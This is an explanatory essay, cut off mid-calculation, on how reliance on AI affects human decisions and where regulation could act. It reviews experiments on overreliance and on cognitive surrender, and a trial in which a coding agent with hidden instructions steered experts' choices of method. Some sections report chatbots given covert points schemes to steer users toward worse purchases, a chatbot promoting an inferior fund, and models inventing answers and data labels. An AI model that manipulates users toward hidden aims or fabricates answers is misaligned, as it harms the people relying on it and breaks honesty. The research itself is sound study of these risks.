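# How relying on AI changes human decisions, and what regulation should target

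## Reliance on AI and the things a rule can target

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system produces a score, a recommendation or an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. Lenders use AI this way to assess loan applications, employers to screen candidates, and doctors to read scans. The person is usually there to catch the system's mistakes. People catch some mistakes but miss others, and they also reject some good advice, so the quality of the final decisions depends on how people use the system as well as on how good the system is. Lawmakers therefore have to choose what a rule should target: the software, the screen that displays its output, the person reading it, the organisation that employs that person, or the final decisions.

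### What the terms mean

Relying on an AI system means letting its output determine or influence one's own decision or action. A driver who turns left because a navigation app shows a left turn is relying on the app. Reliance is a behavior and can occur without trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. People's reports of their own reliance are a weak guide to their behavior. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-rated reliance on an AI system correlated at r = 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation.

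Overreliance is accepting wrong AI output that the person could have rejected, as when a student copies a chatbot's wrong date for a battle even though the right date is in the textbook open in front of them. Underreliance is rejecting output that is right, as when a driver ignores an accurate warning of a traffic jam because the usual road is normally clear.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. A traveller with this bias walks to the gate shown in the airline's app although the departure board shows a different one. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, distinguishes errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output without checking it, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A writer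 makes an error of omission by leaving "form" in place of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it. Shaw and Nave use a stronger term, cognitive surrender, for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability after a period of working with AI. Someone who has followed a navigation app for ten years may no longer be able to cross their own city without it, even if the app never gave a wrong direction. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a failure in a single instance and dependence as a pattern of handing over work one could do oneself. Either can occur without the other, and either can reduce skill. Ibrahim and colleagues worry less about calculators, which are reliable and replace one narrow ability,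 than about chatbots, which are less reliable and can replace writing, reasoning and judgement all at once.

### How experiments measure reliance

The standard method for measuring reliance comes from research on human advice. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Recording both answers lets researchers distinguish people who changed their answer after seeing the advice from people who already agreed with it. Schemmer and colleagues built two ratios on this design, both of which equal 1 for a perfect user. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

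The researchers tested the measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who were wrong at first switched to right advice only 29.59% of the time, which the researchers call severe under-reliance. Participants who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice 71.87% of the time, so they gave way to it 28.13% of the time. They accepted right and wrong advice at almost the same rate, and these figures suggest they could barely tell the two apart. When the software also highlighted the words behind its verdict, switching to right advice rose to 38.87%, and resistance to wrong advice did not change significantly.

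A good system makes few mistakes, so experimenters often arrange for participants to see more of them. Some invent the advice. Schemmer and colleagues used a real classifier that was right 86% of the time, but picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This provides many observations of how people handle errors. But advice that is wrong half the time deserves little deference, so the rate at which participants reject it may not carry over to a tool that is right 86% of the time.

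To learn whether AI assistance improves decisions, researchers need a comparison group that works without it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes such a comparison on 122 low-confidence questions, where human judgement matters most. One form of assistance made people 17.4 percentage points more accurate than unaided people when the AI was right, but produced no significant gain when the AI was wrong.

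Most of this evidence comes from short sessions with non-specialists. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 with lay participants and 20 using the before-and-after design. Many workplaces do not resemble that design, since a loan officer may well see the score before forming a view. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) adds that asking for a first answer can anchor the second. Studies rarely measure deskilling, which a single session would be unlikely to reveal. Reliance on chatbots is harder still to study, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, because a conversation has no single moment of advice and a user may accept only part of an answer.

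### The arithmetic of a joint decision

A joint decision is one to which a person and an AI system both contribute. Take a yes-or-no case, such as whether an insurance claim is fraudulent. The AI is right with probability *a*. The person rejects right advice at rate *w* and wrong advice at rate *r*. With only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice produces the right decision, so the joint decision can come out right in two ways. Either the AI is right and the person follows it, with probability *a*(1 − *w*), or the AI is wrong and the person overrides it, with probability (1 − *a*)*r*. Adding them gives:

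joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time (*a* = 0.9), and a reviewer overturns 5% of its right answers (*w* = 0.05) and corrects 40% of its wrong ones (*r* = 0.4). In 1,000 decisions, the AI gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 of the errors but overturns 45 of the right answers, which leaves 895 right decisions and lowers accuracy from 90% to 89.5%. The 40% catch rate is realistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without explanations and 37.7% when it came with them.

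Review raises accuracy only if the person catches more errors than they introduce. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and the person rejects wrong outputs with probability *r* and right ones with probability *w*, then (1 − *a*)*r* must be greater than *aw*, which means *r*/*w* must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*). At 90% accuracy, the person must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. At 99% accuracy, the ratio must exceed 99.

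| AI accuracy | Right outputs for each wrong one | If *r* = 0.4, review helps only when *w* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

When an AI system is 99% accurate, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors lowers overall accuracy if they also reject more than about one right answer in 250. Even a reviewer who caught every error would lower accuracy by rejecting more than about 1% of right answers. The reviewer in the worked example, with *w* at 0.05, would reduce accuracy from 99% to 94.45%.

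Schoeffer and colleagues, who set out the same calculation, prove two further results. First, a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong rejects both at the same rate, so any overriding lowers expected accuracy if the AI does better than chance. Second, too much overriding lowers accuracy however skilled the person is. For example, if 10% of the AI's outputs are wrong, someone who overrides more than 20% of all outputs must overturn more right answers than wrong ones.

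Real reviewers do sometimes make less accurate judgments than the AI would alone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a lie-detection model was 90% accurate, while people who saw its predictions were 76% accurate. By the formula, they must have reversed at least about 15% of its correct predictions, and more if they caught any of its errors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, found that human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and the gains were where people alone outperformed the AI. The analysis used 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, where the three work.

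The average includes some clear successes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court judgments against people who never answered a lawsuit. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked, but reviewers with the AI generally did better than either alone, because they caught most of its mistakes and mostly accepted its right answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams of humans and AIs scored 81.7%, against about three quarters for the best AI on the team and little more than a third for the humans alone. People who perform poorly without AI can therefore still be useful reviewers, since they may recognise a bad answer even when they could not have produced the right one.

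The three quantities affect one another. Romeo and Conti report that higher accuracy strengthens users' trust and makes automation bias more likely. Improving *a* can therefore lower *r* just when the reviewer needs to be more discerning.

### What accuracy leaves out

The formula counts every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. Let *L* be the harm from a missed error and *c* the harm from a needless override. Review is then worthwhile when (1 − *a*)*rL* is greater than *awc*. In the 90% example, this means a missed error must be more than 1.125 times as harmful as a needless override. With the same reviewer and a 99% system, the threshold rises to about 12.4 times. A hospital could reasonably decide that this threshold is met if the missed error is a tumour and the needless override is a second scan. Rare disasters are the extreme case. If one case in 1,000 is a disaster,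 a system that never predicts one is 99.9% accurate.

Fairness can also get worse while accuracy stays the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the score. The formula also leaves out accountability. A rejected loan applicant may want someone to give reasons and answer for them, and a reviewer who only confirms scores is badly placed to do that, however accurate the scores are. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and in those cases the formula cannot be used because *a* is undefined.

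### Five regulatory targets

A regulatory target is what a rule's duty applies to. One possible target is the system's outputs. A legislature can act on *a* by setting a minimum accuracy or requiring tests for bias before sale. How an output is worded can matter as well as its content. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that chatbots often present fabrications in the same confident language as facts, and suggest training them to convey how uncertain their answers are.

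A rule can instead target the interface, meaning what the person sees and when. It might require a confidence figure beside each score, or make the user record a view before the score appears. Such rules affect *w* and *r*, though not always as their drafters expect. Explanations, the popular remedy, improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, with no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. Raees and Papangelis found better results for designs that force users to think before they accept an answer, and no effect from showing the AI's uncertainty. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points to tasks on which people did better when the software restricted them to a short list of candidate answers.

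The user's conduct is a third possible target. A rule can require people to check each output, stay attentive or complete training. Human oversight, a requirement that a person monitor an AI system and be able to correct or override it, depends heavily on such conduct. The European Union's AI Act includes a prominent example. But a duty to notice errors does not give people the means to notice them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as detecting a signal and lists obstacles, only some of which the user controls: poor interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation and training.

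Employers control most of the other factors that affect how staff rely on AI, which is the argument for regulating the organisation's procedures. A rule might govern caseloads, staffing, training and the power to override. Reviewers who have too little time per case end up approving outputs without properly checking them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training include outputs known to be wrong, and that overriding not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure them on throughput.

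Finally, a rule can target the outcome of joint decisions by requiring whoever deploys a system to measure the resulting errors, disparities or injuries and act on them. Such a rule covers the whole formula and some of what it omits. Ibrahim and colleagues favour judging reliance by outcomes, measured days or weeks later where advice takes that long to have an effect. But it can be hard to find out what the right decision was. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Where the outcome is a death, measurement also comes too late for the person who died.

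A law can also use reliance as a threshold, so that a rule applies only if people depend on the system to a stated degree.

The system is the easiest of these targets to inspect, because its maker can test it before anyone uses it, whereas its users may number in the millions. But a rule that targets only the system governs *a* and not *w* or *r*. The lie-detection model would have passed a 90% accuracy standard, yet the people using it still got almost a quarter of their judgements wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) identifies the missing factor as whether users can tell when to rely on an output and when to override it, which testing the software alone cannot show. Such testing cannot detect deskilling either, because a doctor can lose the ability to diagnose unaided even while using a tool that is always correct.

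## Ordinary people answering questions with a chatbot

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject, and people use them without the training or supervision that a loan officer or a radiologist has. Three sets of experiments published in 2026 measured how a chatbot changes these users' answers and choices.

### Puzzles with an assistant that is often wrong

For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. They used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p. The tempting answer is 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10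 and the pair £1.20.

In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven puzzles in a university laboratory. About a third worked alone. The others could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, which appeared next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short explanation.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half the puzzles, so these averages include many answers reached without it. When they opened it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, and participants who happened to get more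 wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answer unaided. More than half the answers from people working alone were wrong. Someone who already thinks the answer is "10p" and then gets "10p" from the chatbot counts as following wrong advice, although the chatbot only confirmed the mistake. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

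In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with no time limit. Hurried participants who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

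| Share of puzzles right | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

But incentives and feedback improved unaided answers even more than they improved answers given after bad advice. Compared with working alone, wrong chatbot advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the comparison group and almost 19 in the incentive group. People in the incentive group resisted bad advice more often, but they lost more from it because they would have done so much better without it. The experiment also combined money with feedback, so it cannot show which of them helped. The feedback would be hard to reproduce outside a laboratory, because someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form may learn of a mistake a year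 later, or never.

### What changes if the chatbot is usually right

Shaw and Nave had to instruct the chatbot to make these mistakes. Participants who expected it to be reliable had reason to follow it, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. Nave's standard for a good system is that it "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong" (Wharton Executive Education, 2026, from the business school where both work).

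In the first experiment, even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised people's average accuracy on the puzzles from 45.8% to about 51%. A rough estimate from these figures is that a chatbot used in the same way would help people on average if it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, they would get about 67% of the puzzles right. A rule that sets a minimum accuracy would therefore do a lot of good for questions like these, since users mostly adopt whatever answer the chatbot gives.

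Encouraging those users to check more would do less good than it seems. Participants who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, a ratio of less than three to one. Incentives and feedback raised the ratio to about five to one. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the ratio must exceed nine to one for users to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

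The estimate assumes people would treat a reliable chatbot as they treated this one. That is doubtful, because people trust accurate systems more. Participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice.

### Surrender, offloading and learning mathematics

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory adds a System 3, which is reasoning done by an AI system. In cognitive offloading, people hand over part of a task and keep control of the rest. A shopper who multiplies 12 by £3.49 on a calculator has already worked out that they need to multiply, and would notice if the total came to £4,000. In cognitive surrender, people hand over the reasoning as well.

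The researchers could not observe this difference directly, so they inferred it from participants' answers. When the chatbot was wrong, they counted giving its answer as surrender, and overriding it and answering correctly as offloading. By this measure, 73.2% of the consultations that produced wrong advice ended in surrender and 19.7% in offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people overrode the chatbot but still got the puzzle wrong. A participant who reasoned carefully and made the same mistake as the chatbot would count as surrendering. The results are good evidence that people follow wrong advice, but weaker evidence for a third system of thought, because ordinary trust in an adviser would produce much the same behaviour.

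The difference between surrender and offloading matters more when people are supposed to be learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require manipulating a plot on the screen. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time students spent on the two types followed similar trends. Over the next eleven quarters, time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high-school students. There was no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use a chatbot.

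The researchers then looked at a college placement test that some students take under supervision and others take at home. In supervised tests, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students used to get a question right, this would lower the share to about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were getting the answers from a chatbot. A change in the curriculum or in students' ability would not easily explain both results.

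Rismanchian and colleagues argue that calculators did not cause a similar loss, because a student with a calculator still has to plan the solution and judge the result, while a student who pastes the whole problem into a chatbot does neither. They present no comparable data on calculators and did not observe anyone using AI. The students whose study time they measured were also not the ones who took the test. Their estimate of the learning loss is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 44%. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. Their explanation does fit a randomised trial they cite, in which Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 high-school students practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 did 48% better than the others during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it.

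An accuracy standard could make this kind of loss worse, because students have less reason to stop copying solutions when they are correct. The more promising target is which tasks schools or platforms set. Rismanchian and colleagues suggest setting more problems that students cannot easily hand to a chatbot, since supervising everyone would be expensive. They acknowledge that such problems will become harder to design as AI systems learn to read graphs and operate a browser.

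### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how 3,132 people decided whether they knew enough to answer a question. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave the answer blank or write that they did not know. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

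In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. A repeat of the experiment produced rates of 44% and 3%. The three later experiments also measured accuracy. Among participants with no money at stake, those without the chatbot got 27.5% of the questions right, and those with it got 9.2%. Only one experiment asked about confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it.

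Because accuracy dropped, people using the chatbot must have abandoned right answers that they knew or could have worked out, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out. If they had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, the number of right answers would not have fallen.

Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining, so answering made money on average only if the answer was more likely right than wrong. In the first experiment to use these terms, people with the chatbot got 17% of the questions right and declined 2%, losing an average of about 6 cents a question. People without it lost a little over 1 cent. The money did make people more careful. They asked for advice slightly less often, and their accuracy with the chatbot rose from 10% to 17%. When the researchers repeated the payment terms before every question,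 chatbot users declined 8% of questions, up from 2% but still far below the 41% among people without a chatbot.

If a chatbot is usually right about a subject, a person who has read its answer has good grounds for giving that answer instead of saying "I don't know". The participants' mistake was failing to realise that the chatbot was unreliable on this kind of question. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" responses to the same degree. They also tried their questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5. These models often answered five of the six correctly, but all of them failed the question about which vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

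A chatbot could therefore meet a high overall accuracy standard and still invent answers to certain kinds of question, with little warning to its users. A more useful rule for these cases might test whether the chatbot declines questions it cannot answer correctly, because people may stop saying "I don't know" once they have an answer in front of them.

Another possible rule would stop AI answers from appearing unrequested, as they do at the top of many search results. In the last experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared automatically beside each question. Among participants with no money at stake, the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 7%. The results were similar in the previous experiment, where people had to request the answer. The share declined fell from 32% to 2%, and accuracy fell from 28% to 11%. Requiring people to ask made little difference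 because nearly everyone asked, on average for 5.3 of the six questions. A rule against unrequested answers might achieve more where asking takes more effort than pressing a button beside the question.

### Advice with a hidden aim

A chatbot can also give bad advice because the company that runs it has told it to. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025; final version in PNAS, September 2026) tested how people respond to such advice. The 233 participants considered hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again.

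One group talked to a neutral adviser. A second group's adviser had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the user to one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options, and none for the good one. A third group's adviser had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

The hidden aim raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold, according to an account of the published paper in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Most people noticed nothing wrong. In the financial decisions, 86.8% of people whose adviser had only the hidden aim called it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those with a neutral adviser. Adding manipulation tactics did not reliably strengthen the effect, but it may have made the adviser easier to suspect. In the financial decisions, 28.9% of participants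 whose adviser used tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the aim. A law that prohibited particular tactics would therefore miss advisers that had only the hidden aim, which were about as effective and probably harder to notice.

These participants had nothing to lose, and people may think harder about a real purchase. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a similar limitation in the wider field, where most studies measure people's intentions or self-reported AI use and few observe reliance in decisions that matter. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used real money, though only small amounts. Their participants chose between two virtual index funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Which fund was better depended only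 on how much the person invested. Someone who invested 100 units per period would keep about 91 of them after fees in one fund and 89 in the other, before any market gains or losses.

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, 87.2% chose it, and when the chatbot promoted the worse one, only 34.4% did. When asked separately to identify the better fund, the same model was right 99% of the time. It would therefore have passed almost any accuracy test, even though it led most users to the worse fund when instructed to promote it.

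Disclosure did not help either. Greubel and colleagues told another group that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of this group chose the better one, almost the same as without the disclosure. The researchers did not say which fund earned the bonus, so participants had reason to be suspicious but could not tell which fund the advice was biased toward. More specific warnings might work better, but there is some evidence against warnings in general. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people in which biased writing suggestions changed users' opinions on subjects such as the death penalty. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards prevented the shift.

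The case for banning hidden aims is stronger than the case for requiring their disclosure. An inspector with access to a chatbot's instructions, which users cannot see, would easily recognize a points scheme like the one in the PNAS experiment. Inspectors would have to look for such schemes without waiting for complaints, because customers who think the advice was helpful do not complain.

Such a ban would miss slants that the model produces without anyone asking for them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. Flattering the user is another example. To catch these slants, a regulator could require companies to test their chatbots as Greubel and colleagues did, by giving people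 a choice with a known best option and comparing the choices of those who use the chatbot with the choices of those who decide alone.

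## Expert analysts working with an AI agent

Unlike film questions and logic puzzles, many of the questions that clients bring to experts have no right answer. Two competent statisticians can measure the same programme differently and both can defend their method. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by writing and running code, now take part in such choices. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent does the work and offers advice, while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the results in October 2026.

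### The farm advisory trial

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect, analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative ran a subsidised advice service, which about 40% of members had joined. Its board would expand the service if it raised farm productivity by roughly 3% to 4% and end it otherwise, but the board did not define productivity.

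The analysts therefore had to make four choices about method. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two options for each. A Chinese account of the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), reports that every choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. The invented numbers below show how it can. In each row, only the first option meets the board's threshold.

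| Choice | Options | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Yield rises 6% and costs rise 4%. The gain is 6% per hectare, or 1.9% per unit of cost. |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | Enrolled farms produced 6% more than others before joining and 8% more afterwards. The gain is up to 8% by level, or about 2% by change. |
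| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | The enrolled 40% gain 5%, and the rest would gain 1%. The gain is 5%, or 2.6% across all members. |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by production | Nine small farms gain 5%. One large farm, which produces as much as the nine together, gains nothing. The average is 4.5% per farm, or 2.5% by production. |

A competent analyst could choose either levels adjustment or difference-in-differences. Levels adjustment compares the two groups' output directly, after correcting for recorded differences between them. It goes wrong if the data omit a difference that matters, such as how hard the farmers work. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's output changed over time, and goes wrong if the groups would have followed different trends anyway.

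Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8. For every choice, and again for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option while staying honest, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts knew or guessed that their agent had been assigned options to favour.

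### How far the analysts followed the agent

On the four choices of method, analysts chose the option the agent leaned toward 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. Reversing the agent's lean changed the share of analysts choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. Assuming almost no analysts chose an option because the agent leaned against it, the agent's randomly assigned lean determined about 72 of every 100 choices, and analysts would have made the other 28 the same way regardless.

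Many of the analysts probably had no view of their own when the agent gave its preference. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a position still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. The rate was 53 points lower when the agent agreed, which implies that about 7% switched.

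The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was weaker. Reversing its lean on that question moved the recommendation by 17 points. If the lean had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), which is above the conventional 5% limit. Analysts were also 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent leaned that way, though this is less certain still (p = 0.110). Each analyst made only one recommendation, and fifty are too few to measure an effect of this size well.

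The agent could also influence the recommendation through the choice of method. If it persuaded an analyst to measure yield per unit of cost, it might not need to say anything about the recommendation itself. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the assigned leans to predict whether an analyst would recommend expanding or ending the service. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

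The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This matters more for the borderline results than for the 86%, which is too far from 50% for small changes in the analysis to explain. A bigger limitation is that the client was fictional. Analysts with a real client could have asked the board what it meant by productivity, and would have had a reputation to lose. The participants also knew the analytical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. But with fifty participants, the trial could have detected only large differences between more and less experienced analysts.

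### Why "overreliance" does not fit

The trial measured the agent's influence by comparing what people chose when the agent favored one option with what they chose when it favored the other. Both options were defensible, so the accuracy formula for joint decisions does not apply, and calling the analysts' deference overreliance would incorrectly imply that the agent's advice was wrong.

The agent's influence was not necessarily a problem, because its arguments were honest and analysts who found them convincing had a good reason to follow them. The analysts' later accounts are consistent with this kind of persuasion, but also with self-deception or cognitive surrender. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word,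 and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. People persuaded by a colleague also tend to give the colleague's reasons without naming the colleague, especially when asked why they chose a method rather than who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or simply went along.

The agent persuaded most analysts to choose whichever option the coin had picked, and it seldom explained why a competent expert might prefer the other one. An analyst who heard only the case for yield per hectare may have had good reasons for choosing it, but would probably have had equally good reasons for choosing yield per unit of cost if the coin had landed the other way. The cooperative thought it was paying for an expert's judgement on that question, but the coin mostly determined the answer.

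### Fewer errors, but not a fair comparison

The agent may also have made the analyses much better. IT之家 reports severe flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A client might gladly accept an agent's tendency to favor certain statistical methods if the analyses had that many fewer mistakes.

The agent's leans were randomised, but this comparison apparently was not. According to 新智元, 11 of the 61 recruits chose to work without AI and served as the reference group. The percentages therefore correspond to about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with a group this small, but people who decline to use an agent may differ in skill, habits or patience from people who accept one. The size of the gain will remain unknown until someone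 randomly assigns analysts to work with or without AI.

*Beyond Black Boxes* randomly assigned 976 managers to work on business strategy, rather than statistics, with a purpose-built system of several agents, with the general model GPT-4o, or without AI. Experienced managers produced better work and did not become overconfident, while highly educated managers became more confident even though their work did not improve. So some professionals do benefit, but how well people think they did is a poor guide to who benefits.

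An agent can also introduce severe errors of its own. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals, from designers to data scientists, as they spent 30 minutes with a coding agent on a task that a large software company had used in hiring. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions pointed this out. Without guidance, the agent makes up the missing labels. It might label everyone who sends few messages as a leaver, then train a model to predict leaving from the number of messages sent. Such a model scores above 90% accuracy against these made-up labels but does not show who will resign. Eleven of the 20 submissions had this flaw, and only 15 included a trained model.

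Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. Those with more expertise tended to break the problem into parts and question the agent's assumptions, and they finished less of the task. Participants who trusted AI more tended to be more confident and satisfied, but they did not tend to produce better work. Ma and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses for larger studies, which is appropriate given that the study had 20 participants and a half-hour limit.

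Together, the two studies suggest that expertise helps data scientists recognise mistakes, such as a circular label, but protects them less when an agent recommends one sound method over another, because there is no mistake to find. A reviewer who checks the finished analysis for errors will miss this influence for the same reason.

Analysts may still need their skills later, when they have to explain or defend the choice. In Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, one early-career biologist described limiting AI use while learning skills to teach future students. The farm trial and the hiring task were both too short to show whether analysts lose such skills by delegating.

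### Ten analysts who use the same model

One analyst's deference to an AI agent affects one report. If many analysts use the same model, their reports may agree because of the model, and readers may mistake that agreement for evidence that their conclusions are correct.

Suppose ten analysts each make the same choice separately, and that analysts without an agent split evenly between the two options. There are 1,024 equally likely patterns of answers. In two of them everyone agrees, and in 20 there is a single dissenter, so the ten agree nine to one or better 22 times in 1,024, or about 2% of the time. Now let all ten use a model with the same lean, and let each follow it 86% of the time:

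- all ten follow the lean: 0.86<sup>10</sup> ≈ 22%
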